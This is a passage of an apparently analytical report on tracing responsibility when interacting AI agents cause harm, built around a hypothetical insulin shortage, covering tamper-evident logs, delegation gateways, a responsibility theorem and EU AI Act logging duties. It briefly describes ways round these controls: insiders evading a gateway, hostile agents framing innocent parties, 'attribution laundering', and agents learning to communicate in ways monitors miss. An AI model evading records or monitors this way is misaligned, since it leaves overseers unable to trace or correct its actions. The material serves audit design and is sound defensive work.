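This gives a general test. Let $h$ be a possible history, $F(h)$ the record it would leave, and $Q(h)$ the true answer to the investigators' question. The answer is not identifiable if there are two possible histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ for which

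$$F(h_1) = F(h_2) \quad \text{but} \quad Q(h_1) \neq Q(h_2)$$

Mishra and Sharad's proof about delegations is one case of this, where $Q$ is the question of whose task an action belonged to. The test applies to one question at a time, so a log that can't show whose task the hospital's agent was working on may still show what the agent read and when. Both histories also have to be possible. Anything that rules one out, such as a permission the agent lacked, can settle the question.

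A record that fails the test may still narrow the range of possible answers. Du and Chen describe two commands that were each enough to cause a harm, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If someone deletes one command from the record, the other might have been the only cause, with a degree of 1. Their system, Audita, then reports a range from 1/2 to 1. In 450 tests with deleted evidence, the reported range always contained the true value.

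### Costly, missing and unanswerable

Many unexplained harms don't meet this test, because the evidence exists but is hard to obtain or interpret. The carrier might have the log entry that would settle the argument over the van but refuse to hand it over without a court order. Or the firms might share everything, but finding the decisive step might take thousands of re-runs. More time, money or legal power would help in both cases.

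None of these helps if the evidence was never created. If no system saved the freight prices that the distributor's agent read, a court can't order anyone to produce them. Evidence that someone created and then deleted may be equally unavailable, but the deletion may be a sign that somebody had something to hide.

Investigators need a way to tell deleted evidence from evidence that never existed. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators sign and publish a statement before their agents start work. The statement would list the channels the system records, any known channels it doesn't, and how long the operator will keep the records. If an entry is missing from a channel the operator promised to record, investigators know that something went wrong. If the operator never promised to record that channel, they can't infer anything about what happened from the missing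 entry.

Even a perfect record would leave some questions open, such as how to divide responsibility between firms that each caused the harm.

### Different histories with the same record

Each row below gives two histories of the insulin case that would leave the same record if one kind of information were missing.

| Missing information | One history | Another history | What would separate them |
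|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The distributor cancelled, then the carrier reassigned the van | The carrier reassigned the van, then the distributor cancelled | The identifier of the message each agent acted on |
| Delegation | The hospital's agent cut the order for the pharmacist | It cut the order for the finance manager | An identifier for the delegation, attached to the action |
| Inputs | Freight prices were normal, and the distributor's agent cancelled because the order was small | Freight prices were so high that it would have cancelled any order | A copy of the prices it read |
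| Randomness | The distributor's agent would have accepted a full order that morning | It would have cancelled a full order too | The random draw behind its decision |
| Outside messages | The distributor's agent reacted to the hospital's order | It reacted to an unrecorded chat message | The full input to each model call, with the source of each part |
| Authorship | The distributor's agent sent the cancellation notice | Someone at the carrier added the notice to its log later | The sender's digital signature |

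Message identifiers can show the order of events even when clock errors obscure it. In Du and Chen's system, every message lists the hashes of the messages that its sender acted on. A hash is a short code computed from a message's content, so nobody can know it before the message exists. If the carrier's reassignment includes the hash of the cancellation notice, the notice must have come first. If neither firm had heard from the other, the order may stay unknown.

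A delegation identifier is reliable only if the agent can't choose it, because a compromised agent could otherwise attach its actions to someone else's task. Mishra and Sharad want a gateway, software that all the agent's tool calls pass through, to issue the identifier and tie it to an authenticated person or service. The gateway would also mark any action that arrived without a delegation, so that investigators wouldn't mistake it for an action with a missing entry. In Mishra and Sharad's simulation of parallel searches, using only the time of each event, without such an identifier, left a median of 169 possible ways to group the events into tasks.

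*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends saving whatever outside information a tool read, along with the time. Keeping only a hash takes less storage, and investigators can use the hash to check a copy of the freight prices that somebody produces later. But if nobody kept a copy, they can't recover the prices from the hash.

If a log omits a random number that an agent's software drew, investigators may be unable to tell what caused the agent's action. Suppose re-runs show that the distributor's agent cancels 60% of reduced orders and 40% of full ones. Its software draws a number between 0 and 1, and cancels a reduced order if the number is below 0.6 and a full order if it is below 0.4. The log shows a reduced order and a cancellation but not the number, which must have been below 0.6. If it was 0.5, a full order would have gone ahead, so the hospital's cut was a but-for cause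 of the cancellation. If it was 0.3, the agent would have cancelled either way.

More re-runs would measure the 60% and the 40% more precisely, but wouldn't reveal which number came up that morning. Investigators could say at most that the cut had a one-in-three chance of having made the difference, because a third of the numbers below 0.6 lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

Even that figure depends on knowing how the software turns numbers into decisions. Suppose it cancelled full orders only when the number was above 0.6. It would still cancel 40% of them, but any number that led it to cancel a reduced order would have let a full order through, so the cut would certainly have made the difference. If investigators have only the two percentages, the chance that the cut made the difference could be anywhere from one in three to certainty.

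*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends storing the key from which the software derives each random draw, a step it calls "free at design time and impossible to add afterwards". With a hosted model, the key may not be enough to reproduce the output, because server load can also change it.

Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents in their simulation outside the recorded channel, which hid 0.157 of the responsibility from Audita. In 1,200 runs, Audita never assigned anyone too much responsibility as a result, but it missed some of the responsibility that agents had. It can therefore clear an agent only on the recorded evidence.

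An exact replay can sometimes reveal that a message is missing from the record. If the distributor's agent receives the same recorded inputs and randomness but doesn't cancel, something outside the record must have influenced its original decision. Investigators would need a fuller record to find out what it was. Sardianos and colleagues would record every model call, tool call, message between agents, write to memory and delegation. The model calls seem especially valuable, because a chat message can sway a language model only by becoming part of its input. A record of the full input would therefore contain the message even if nobody had known about the chat. In their design, the recording software also labels the source of each part of the input, so investigators don't have to trust the agent's own account.

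Signatures guard against false entries. Du and Chen added the same forgeries to a signed record and an unsigned copy. In the signed record, the forgeries failed verification and didn't affect Audita's verdict. In the unsigned copy, they made Audita blame an innocent party in all 450 tests. Signatures don't protect against someone who has stolen a key.

A record can be signed, or tamper-evident in some other way, and still be incomplete. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries on each channel so that a missing entry leaves a gap. If the firm that keeps the log is dishonest, they rely on comparing its log with other firms' records. For example, the distributor could leave out a notice it had sent, but the carrier would still have its copy.

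### Evidence from outside the logs

A strong objection is that investigators seldom depend on one set of logs. They also use payment and network records, witnesses, and fragments left on other systems. In the Hugging Face case, much of the evidence came from an outside computing environment and a storage account, where nobody had kept it with an investigation in mind.

The objection is right that a cause is only ever unidentifiable relative to some body of evidence. If $G(h)$ is everything that a history leaves behind outside the main record, then $G(h_1)$ and $G(h_2)$ have to match as well. Outside evidence could separate several of the pairs in the insulin case:

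- If both firms' messages passed through one cloud provider, its network records might put them in order by a single clock.
- The freight exchange might have kept its old prices.
- The model vendor might still have the text of the call, including the agent's instructions and any chat messages it had read.
- The distributor's backups might show that it never sent the notice in the carrier's log.

Other evidence would be too coarse. A tracker could show when the van drove away, but the two agents' decisions were only 45 milliseconds apart. The pharmacist and the finance manager could both truthfully testify that they had given the hospital's agent a task, but nobody was watching the agent, so neither would know which task it was working on when it cut the order.

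Outside evidence can't reveal the missing random draw unless the system that ran the model stored it. The draw affected the world only through the agent's decision to cancel. That decision was the same in both histories, so everything that followed from it would be the same too, including every payment and everything a witness saw.

For a cause to be truly beyond recovery, each outside source must fail for at least one of these reasons:

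- The difference between the histories left no mark on it.
- It recorded the difference too coarsely.
- Its owner deleted the relevant part before anyone asked for it.
- It came from the party whose honesty is in doubt, and nobody can check it independently.

This list excludes sources that investigators haven't found or can't get permission to see, because that evidence is hard to obtain but investigators might still find the cause.

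These conditions will seldom all hold when investigators are trying to identify who ran an agent, because running one usually involves accounts, payments and network connections. They seem much more likely to hold when investigators are trying to explain why an agent took a particular step, because that step may depend on text and random draws that existed for a few milliseconds inside one firm. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern, since outside evidence helped identify the operator but not the agents' aims.

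Investigators may also know that one history is more likely than the other. If the hospital's agent makes 95% of its order changes for pharmacists, it probably made this one for a pharmacist too. But this inference rests only on the agent's usual work, so investigators would draw the same conclusion even if the agent had been acting for the finance manager that morning.

### What a perfect record would leave open

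Even with a perfect record of events, investigators might be unable to name one agent that caused the harm, because no single agent did. Reid and colleagues conclude that when harm emerges from many reasonable actions, investigators can attribute it only to the participating agents as a group.

Sardianos and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Let $A$ be the set of all the agents, and let $v(S)$ be how much the probability of harm falls if investigators re-run events without the agents in a group $S$. Their measure, written here as $s$, is

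$$s = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a \in A} v(\{a\})}{v(A)}$$

The 20 hospitals each ordered 60 packs of insulin from a distributor that had only 1,100. Removing one hospital's order would still leave orders for 1,140 packs, so each agent's own effect is zero. Removing all the agents would prevent the shortage, so $v(A)$ is 1 and $s$ is 1. If there were two agents and removing either would have prevented the harm, $s$ would be −1.

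A value near 1 means that the combination produced the harm. Sardianos and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, partly because someone could create the pattern on purpose. In what they call attribution laundering, an operator might split a harmful act among interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

Some questions of fault also stay open even when the record is perfect. Du and Chen prove a limit called the completeness barrier. If a rule judges an agent only by its recorded conduct and the inputs it had, it cannot both clear every agent that followed its duties and find at fault every agent whose wrong output caused harm. Suppose the forecasting firm's agent used the approved data and method but still predicted too little demand for insulin. The rule would have to clear the agent because it followed its duties, and also find it at fault because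 its wrong forecast caused the shortage.

Du and Chen show that a rule that recognises wrong answers, which might get around this problem, would be at least as hard to build as a checker for the task itself. For example, a record might show an agent that works through a maths problem, follows all its duties and gives an answer that others then rely on. If the rule flags the record exactly when the answer is wrong, anyone could use it to check answers to such problems.

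The first part of this proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and neither part stops investigators from finding a cause. A re-run could still show that a better forecast would have prevented the shortage. The proof's limit also applies only to investigators who rely on the record alone. By the next morning the hospital knows how much insulin its wards needed, so it can easily tell that the forecast was wrong, but it still has to decide whether a careful but wrong forecast counts as a fault.

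### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that it is sometimes impossible to divide responsibility fully among individuals. Their theorem, from April 2026, covers people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor might act on a model's advice and then enter updates that change the model's next advice. They require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

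1. Attributability: a party bears responsibility for an outcome only if its action affected the outcome's probability.
2. Foreseeability bound: a party's share can't exceed the probability that it could have given the outcome when it acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches a set minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

One measure of an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If these are 0.8 and 0.75, the agent's autonomy is 0.6.

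Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. Autonomous agents make a loop's results harder to predict, and Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a limit of $1 - \Lambda$ on how well any member can foresee them. By the foreseeability bound, this is also the most responsibility that any member can bear. If the smallest loop containing both people and AI agents has $n$ members, their shares can add up to 1 only if

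$$n(1 - \Lambda) \geq 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \Lambda \leq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Above this threshold, which they call the Accountability Horizon, no division satisfies all the axioms.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Autonomy | Most that each can bear | Share left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

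Larger loops tolerate more autonomy because more members can take a share. The paper's formula clearly shows this, although one sentence in the paper implies the reverse.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups of five people and five AI agents. The unassigned share of responsibility was zero in every group below the threshold and positive in every group above it. But they calculated that share as $1 - n(1 - \Lambda)$, which is positive exactly when $\Lambda$ exceeds the threshold, $1 - 1/n$, so only a programming error could have produced a different result. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency. None of their three main examples, which use invented figures, crosses the threshold. To get an example that does, they raised the autonomy in a loop of three traders and trading agents from 0.621 to 0.7, which left 10% of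 the responsibility unassigned.

The theorem assumes that the causal facts are known, so it doesn't limit how well investigators can reconstruct events. The chain in the insulin case, from the forecast to the van, contains no loop between people and AI agents, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however autonomous the agents are. A single missing message identifier could still make the cause unrecoverable. With the doctor and the model, a complete record might let investigators re-run every step and establish what happened, but the theorem would still rule out a full division of responsibility.

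How much the theorem matters depends on whether one accepts its axioms. Rejecting non-vacuity doesn't remove the contradiction, which comes from the other three axioms. The impossibility also seems to remain if attributability requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome, as some relational traditions of ethics might hold. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that this change would remove it, but they also assume that anyone who had no effect on an outcome could not have foreseen it, so the foreseeability bound would still limit outsiders' shares to zero.

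The foreseeability bound is easier to challenge. Suppose a manager at the distributor knows that a cost-saving change has a 10% chance of leaving a ward without insulin, and makes it anyway. If the ward runs out and nobody else affected the outcome, the bound still limits the manager's share to 10%. The other 90% cannot be assigned to anyone, even though no AI agent took part. This axiom therefore conflicts with completeness in cases of ordinary risk-taking as well as those involving autonomous agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a full division exists below the threshold avoids such cases by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1.

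A critic can also reject completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1, since Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility measure each party's part in a harm without meeting it. If the shares had to add up to only 0.8, the threshold for a loop of two would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Tibebu and Shemtaga object that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance, and point to joint and several liability, under which each defendant can owe the full amount for an indivisible harm. But that rule lets a victim recover the whole loss without anyone having to divide responsibility into complete shares.

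## What a record must contain

A firm can close many of the gaps in the insulin record, but only if it decides what to record before anything goes wrong. How much it must record depends on how the record will be used. An ordered list of steps is easy to keep. A record that allows a re-run must hold much more, and one that rival firms will accept in a dispute must also be hard to alter.

### Four levels of record

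The appendix to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* sets out four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. At the lowest, a company has a general description of its system and logs in whatever detail it chooses. These may be enough to monitor the system as a whole, but not to explain one decision. Twelve requirements make up the other three levels:

| Level | What the company records | Example from the insulin case |
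|---|---|---|
| Reconstructable | An identifier for the whole run, the number of each step, and the earlier step whose output it used | The order cut was step 4 of run 7f and used the forecast from step 1 |
| Reconstructable | The type of each step, such as a model call, a tool call or a retrieval | Step 4 was a tool call |
| Reconstructable | Every input and output, or a hash of it with the content kept elsewhere | The text of the forecast |
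| Reconstructable | The rule that defines the outcome, which must not rely on a model | A ward has no insulin at 8 a.m. |
| Replayable | The key behind each random draw | A key made from the run, the step and the number of the re-run |
| Replayable | The probabilities from which the model chose | "Cut" 60%, "keep" 40% |
| Replayable | The versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether server load can change the output | The model version at 10:00 that morning |
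| Replayable | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Reading stock levels is safe, but cancelling a delivery is not |
| Replayable | Outside information as the agent saw it, with the time | The freight prices at 10:00 |
| Contestable | The whole run, for as long as the company keeps the system's documentation | The logs last as long as the description of the purchasing agent |
| Contestable | An identifier that all the firms share, and a list of who holds which part | One order number, with the van records at the carrier |
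| Contestable | Whether each measured effect was positive or negative, and how often a percentage based on the effects was undefined | The cut raised the cancellation rate by 92 percentage points |

The list has a few practical problems. A hospital that uses a hosted model can't record the model's probabilities or details of the vendor's hardware unless the vendor supplies this information, so it would need to negotiate for much of what the replayable level requires. The rule for outcomes works for an empty ward, but identifying harms such as bad advice often takes judgement that can't be reduced to a simple rule. The first requirement covers only one earlier step, but a step may use the output of several.

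Mahale derived the requirements from the inputs to his measures of causation, and no company has yet tried to meet them. He says that meeting them would make attribution possible, but does not claim that it would make attribution accurate.

### Attaching a delegation to each action

None of the twelve requirements identifies whose task a step belonged to. A firm could meet them all and still not know whether its agent cut the insulin order for the pharmacist or the finance manager. The gateway that Mishra and Sharad propose would supply this. At the hospital, it could be a separate program that handles all the agent's network traffic, and it would work like this:

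1. The pharmacist signs in and gives the agent a task. The gateway issues a delegation identifier and ties it to the pharmacist's verified identity and the time.
2. The agent asks the order system to reduce the insulin order. The gateway intercepts the request and attaches the identifier.
3. The gateway translates the order system's own command into a standard verb. The basic verbs are "read", "write", "share" and "invoke", and changing an order counts as "write".
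4. The gateway passes the request on and stores an event that includes the result.

The record of each event must include the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the person who started it, the agent, the tool and the verb. Other fields are optional, including the parent delegation, which links a task to the larger task it came from. A firm whose agents delegate to other agents should require that field.

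The agent can add its own notes, but if they conflict with what the gateway recorded, the gateway's record takes precedence and the conflict itself may be worth investigating. If the agent works on the pharmacist's and the finance manager's tasks in the same session, the gateway may have to rely on the agent to identify which task a request belongs to. The hospital would be safer running each task in its own session.

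Mishra and Sharad consider how an insider might evade the gateway. The insider could use a tool it doesn't cover. The gateway would then record nothing, although investigators may notice that a tool on the firm's list has stopped appearing in the records. The insider could instead split a task into many small delegations, such as ten that each read one sensitive document and an eleventh that shares what they found. Each delegation looks harmless alone, but all eleven can be traced to the same person. The insider could also try to use somebody else's identifier, which the gateway can detect when one identifier appears with two people.

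The gateway doesn't need to store prompts or documents. Leaving them out protects privacy, but the gateway's events alone can't support a re-run or show why an agent acted. If an attacker's hidden instruction made the agent cut the order during the pharmacist's task, the event would still name the pharmacist.

### Signing, citing and sealing messages

A delegation identifier is little use in a dispute if one side can quietly edit the log. Du and Chen designed Audita's messages to make such edits visible. Each message is a set of five items:

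$$m = (a, \pi, C, \varphi, \sigma)$$

Here $a$ is the author, $\pi$ is the content, $C$ lists the hashes of the messages the author acted on, and $\varphi$ is the effect the author expects. The signature $\sigma$ covers the other four. A system called the recorder adds each message to a log, and the recipient signs a receipt. Audita rejects any command that cites no messages.

The recorder closes a batch of messages at fixed intervals and seals it with a Merkle tree. It combines the messages' hashes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. The recorder signs and publishes the root and links it to the previous batch, so nobody can replace an old batch without also changing the later ones.

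The insulin case gives a small example. Real hashes are very long numbers, but this example uses two-digit ones. Combining two hashes here means tripling the first, adding the second and keeping the last two digits.

| Message | Author | Cites | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the insulin order | Hospital | The forecast, in an earlier batch | 17 |
| Cancel the delivery | Distributor | 17 | 42 |
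| Reassign the van | Carrier | 42 | 85 |

Combining the first two hashes gives 3 × 17 + 42 = 93. Combining that with the third gives 3 × 93 + 85 = 364, so the root is 64. The recorder publishes 64, and all four firms keep a copy.

Suppose someone deletes the cancellation from the log. The carrier's message still cites 42, but no remaining message has that hash, and the two remaining hashes combine to 36 instead of 64. Investigators know that a message is missing, that it existed before the carrier reassigned the van, and that the carrier said it had acted on that message. The carrier's receipt should show that the distributor sent the missing message.

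They don't know what the message said, but if anyone produces a copy, they can hash it and check whether the result is 42. Many texts would share a two-digit hash, whereas with real hashes nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches.

The distributor can't rewrite the message undetected either. It could change "cancel" to "delay" and sign the new version with its own key, but the new hash would not match the carrier's citation or the published root.

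If someone deleted the carrier's message instead, no later message would cite it, but the root would still fail to match. Before closing the batch, however, a dishonest recorder could leave the message out of the root, and only a receipt or another firm's copy would expose the omission. Shorter batches reduce this risk.

Under Du and Chen's definition, a message counts as verified only if every message it cites is still on file, so in this example deleting the cancellation would also disqualify the carrier's message. But their proofs about deletion assume that a message stays valid when one it cites is deleted, which is presumably what they intended.

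In Audita's tests, deleting messages never raised its error in assigning responsibility above 0.122, while adding forgeries to an unsigned log produced errors of up to 0.365. Audita flagged every deletion and named the missing message's author. It reports a party's responsibility as a range, and a guilty party that deletes evidence can lower the bottom of its range but not the top.

Some attacks need no tampering. A hostile agent can make an innocent party's message a cause of the harm even though every message carries a valid signature. Audita identified the attacker in all 600 incidents of this kind, and in 330 further tests in which the attacker tried to blame the scheme on a harmless third party. But Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests mainly confirm that the software does what the theorems predict, and a real attacker might try something else.

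A signed message can also be false. If the distributor signs the message "cancelled because the carrier had no van", it can't later deny having given that reason, but the carrier may have had one. The expected effect $\varphi$ helps a little, since investigators can compare it with what happened to the delivery.

Citations have the same limit, and language models may make it worse. An agent that lists the messages it acted on may be wrong about what influenced it. Its software could instead cite everything in the model's input. That would be more reliable, but it would show only what the agent had read, not what changed its decision.

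### Sharing an audit between firms

Du and Chen describe two ways to run the recorder. In the first, a single operator runs it and publishes the roots in a public log. In the second, a group that might include the operator, the vendors and an insurer jointly signs every batch, so that no member can rewrite it alone.

Reid and colleagues recommend combining signed logs with shared identities. Each firm would keep the segment of the log that covers its own agents, and investigators would assemble the segments when they need them. Each segment would record every agent's actions, handoffs, changes of state, intermediate outputs and relevant context, under an identifier for that running instance of the agent.

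In the insulin case, the investigators would ask each firm for its entries about the order, check the signatures and match the messages. Suppose the distributor's segment contains a cancellation notice and the carrier's doesn't. At least one segment is then wrong or incomplete, and the dispute over the van depends on whether the notice arrived. If the carrier signed a receipt for it, the distributor can produce the receipt to prove that it did.

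Merkle trees would let a firm prove that one message belongs to a batch without revealing the others. The carrier could show investigators its reassignment message and the number 93. The investigators would hash the message to get 85, combine that with 93 and check that the result matches the published root of 64, without seeing the hospital's order or the distributor's notice. The proof stays short for large batches because each extra hash doubles the number of messages a batch can hold. A batch of a million messages needs only about 20 hashes.

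Reid and colleagues also suggest that, to guard against unauthorised deals, both agents send a structured statement of the terms before either commits. The two firms' logs would then contain matching entries, which investigators could use even if the firms shared nothing else.

Keeping tamper-evident logs across organisations is still a proposal. Reid and colleagues cite a standard for such logs, AIUC-1, which covers several principals inside one organisation. They argue that the same idea would work between organisations. The parts are well understood, but the paper gives no example of competing firms running such a system together.

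### Standards in late 2026

Firms could join their records more easily if they used the same format. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents could provide one, but they were still in development in November. According to Du and Chen, the conventions also have no field that ties an entry to a party who signs it, and no way to prove that a trace is complete. They kept Audita's format close to the conventions so that firms could add citations, expected effects and random seeds to their existing logs.

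Several people have posted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit. None is a standard yet. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) fits the insulin case best. It proposes that each system generate its own audit records and pass audit information along with the work, so that investigators can connect what a user intended, what authority the agent received and what it did.

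Other drafts concentrate on the log itself. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record with required fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, and signatures are optional. Du and Chen point out that this format assumes a single writer and has no receipts or links between agents' messages. Proof-of-Behavior, another IETF draft, lets one agent's log refer to another's and requires a policy check before each action.

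Two proposals address the problem of a firm keeping the evidence that could be used against it. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party hold the records, because operators can alter their own logs. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log whose entries the audited party can't forge, but it covers the creation, status and revocation of agents' identities, not everything they do. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) takes a simpler approach and packs a session's signed log into one file with a script that checks it.

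Internet-Drafts expire after about six months unless they are renewed. The versions from Stone, Emirdag, Kuehlewind and Birkholz, and Hood were due to expire between 18 September and 27 November 2026. Sharif posted a second version in August, which expires on 19 February 2027. A firm choosing a format now could easily pick one that nobody maintains a year later.

Official bodies have not settled what a record must contain either. NIST is still working on baseline requirements for identifying agents, and European standards bodies are drafting a standard for AI logs. Mahale cites a 2026 survey which found that researchers had proposed ways to measure how good a record is, but had not agreed on definitions or adopted any way of testing these measures.

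### What recording costs

The available measurements suggest that identifiers and signatures are cheap:

| Method | Storage | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Sharad's gateway | 588 bytes per event, up from 341 | At most 0.01 ms for half of calls and 0.29 ms for 95% |
| Du and Chen's signed messages | 393 bytes per message, 118 KB per incident | not given |
| Stone's minimal record | About 200 bytes | not given |

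A firm whose agents made a million tool calls a day would store about 215 gigabytes of gateway events a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The delay is very small, even compared with the 255 milliseconds of the insulin sequence. Mishra and Sharad measured storage and delay in a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events, and they expect both to rise in full-scale use.

The gateway should also save investigators work. By Mishra and Sharad's count, answering a typical question about a delegation takes 6 to 14 steps of matching and cleaning data with ordinary logs, and 1 to 3 with theirs.

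Storing the content takes far more space. If a model reads 50,000 tokens before a decision, the text takes up roughly 200 kilobytes, about 340 times as much as the gateway's event. An agent usually rereads most of the same text at its next step, so a firm can save space by storing only what has changed.

The probabilities behind each choice take up the most storage. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens and the firm stores each probability in two bytes, the record needs 200 kilobytes for every token the model writes, or 100 megabytes for a 500-token reply. Mahale would accept a summary of the probabilities if it contained enough information for the replay, and he expects companies to bargain over this requirement first. Without the probabilities or such a summary, investigators can still estimate effects, but with more uncertainty. Mahale's cost estimates come from reasoning rather than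 measurement, so nobody knows what a full replayable record would cost a working business.

### Objections to keeping the record

A full record of what the hospital's agent read could include patients' names and treatments, and the hospital might have to keep it for years. Du and Chen would encrypt such content, store it separately, and put only its hash in the sealed log. The hospital could then erase the content by destroying the encryption key, without breaking the seal. However, nobody could re-run the step afterwards, so the hospital would lose part of the evidence.

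A hash can also reveal the message it is meant to hide. Anyone who knew the format of the hospital's orders could hash every plausible quantity of insulin and see which result matched the recorded hash. Adding a secret random value to the message before hashing it prevents this.

Reid and colleagues also suggest that agents work with placeholders, such as a patient number that means nothing outside the hospital, while separate software inserts the real details when an authorised system needs them. This may avoid much of the conflict, because if the agent saw only placeholders, its log would contain only placeholders, and investigators could still re-run its decisions exactly. It wouldn't work where the agent needs the sensitive detail itself, such as a patient's dose.

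Firms also want to protect trade secrets. They can keep their own segments and disclose individual messages, but a re-run requires the agent's instructions and the prices it saw, which a distributor won't want to give to a customer. An independent investigator could do the re-run on the distributor's premises and report only the result, much as METR's researchers worked inside OpenAI, but the distributor would then have some control over what the investigator saw.

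Attackers also have reason to steal a detailed log, because it may contain working credentials, as the logs from the Hugging Face intrusion did. A firm that records every input collects credentials routinely. The recording systems are targets too, since an attacker who took over the gateway, for example, could attribute actions to the wrong person. Mishra and Sharad leave the gateway's own security to other measures, and Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a signing key.

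Recording could make agents harder to understand. Reid and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on what monitors find in their reasoning, the agents may learn to communicate in ways that monitors miss. They recommend keeping both the monitored messages and the monitors' scores out of training.

Probably the hardest objection is that a good record can be used against the firm that made it. Reid and colleagues think that worry about reputation is one reason public databases contain mostly dramatic failures and few of the subtler ones that firms find internally. Careful firms have a reason to keep signed records, which can show that they did what they were supposed to do. But if recording is voluntary, careless firms, whose records investigators most need, may be the least likely to keep them.

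Mahale acknowledges that no single provider can meet his requirement for a shared identifier across firms. If the carrier refuses to take part, the distributor can still sign and store its own copy of every notice it sends. This would show what the distributor says it sent, but not that the carrier received it. To get evidence of receipt, the distributor could send its notices through an outside messaging service that keeps delivery records, or give valuable loads only to carriers whose agents sign receipts. A marketplace could make signing a condition of entry. On the open internet nobody can impose such a condition on everyone, so a firm dealing with an agent that won't sign must either accept the gap in its record or turn that agent away.

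## Record-keeping duties and proof of causation in law

If the carrier won't keep the log entry that would settle the dispute over the van, its trading partners can do little about it. Legislators can require firms to keep such records, and can decide who loses in court when a record is missing. The EU has tried both, but its logging duties don't apply yet and probably wouldn't cover the insulin case if they did.

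### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies its logging duties only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets access to essential services, and others because they are part of a product that already needs safety approval. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. An agent's operator is therefore usually its deployer, and may also be its provider if it built the agent.

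| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73(6) | Provider | Investigate serious incidents without spoiling the evidence |
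| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in certain decisions about people |

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. Finding the cause of a particular harm isn't one of these purposes, though the logs may help with it. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant.

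A guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios contrasts the ten years that documentation must be kept with the six months for logs. An investigator could therefore find a full description of how an agent was supposed to work but no record of what it did. Six months is a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. But it took about four months to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents, so logs kept only for the minimum could be deleted before a slightly slower investigation finished.

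Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, protects some of the other evidence. After a serious incident, such as a death, the provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes until it has told the authorities. This would help investigators re-run an agent, since the provider couldn't lawfully correct the agent's instructions before reporting. It wouldn't preserve the web pages the agent had read or a trading partner's agent.

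Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to the regulation, the duties were delayed because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

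*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* identifies a gap that this created. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, so people can ask for an explanation 16 months before the Act requires the logs that could support one. A deployer might reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have also been postponed, so no system is high-risk yet. Even if the right applies, the deployer must explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the required records would not show which measure of causation the explanation used.

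### Rules for one system and its provider

None of the four agents in the insulin case is clearly high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary purchasing, forecasting or haulage. The patients on the ward couldn't easily use Article 86 either, because the agents made decisions about stock and vans, not about individual patients.

Even if the distributor's agent were high-risk and the distributor had to keep logs, the carrier would have no such duty. Nothing would require the two firms to use a common identifier or share their records with each other. The Act gives public authorities access to logs, so an authority might be able to reconstruct the chain of events, but a patient would need some other law to obtain the logs.

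Two provisions of the AI Act cover more than a single system, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 72(2) requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including their interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", but it doesn't require the operators of those other systems to supply data. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components. This could give the distributor's provider access to the model vendor's records. The agreement wouldn't cover the carrier, because the carrier's agent deals with the distributor's agent but isn't a component of it.

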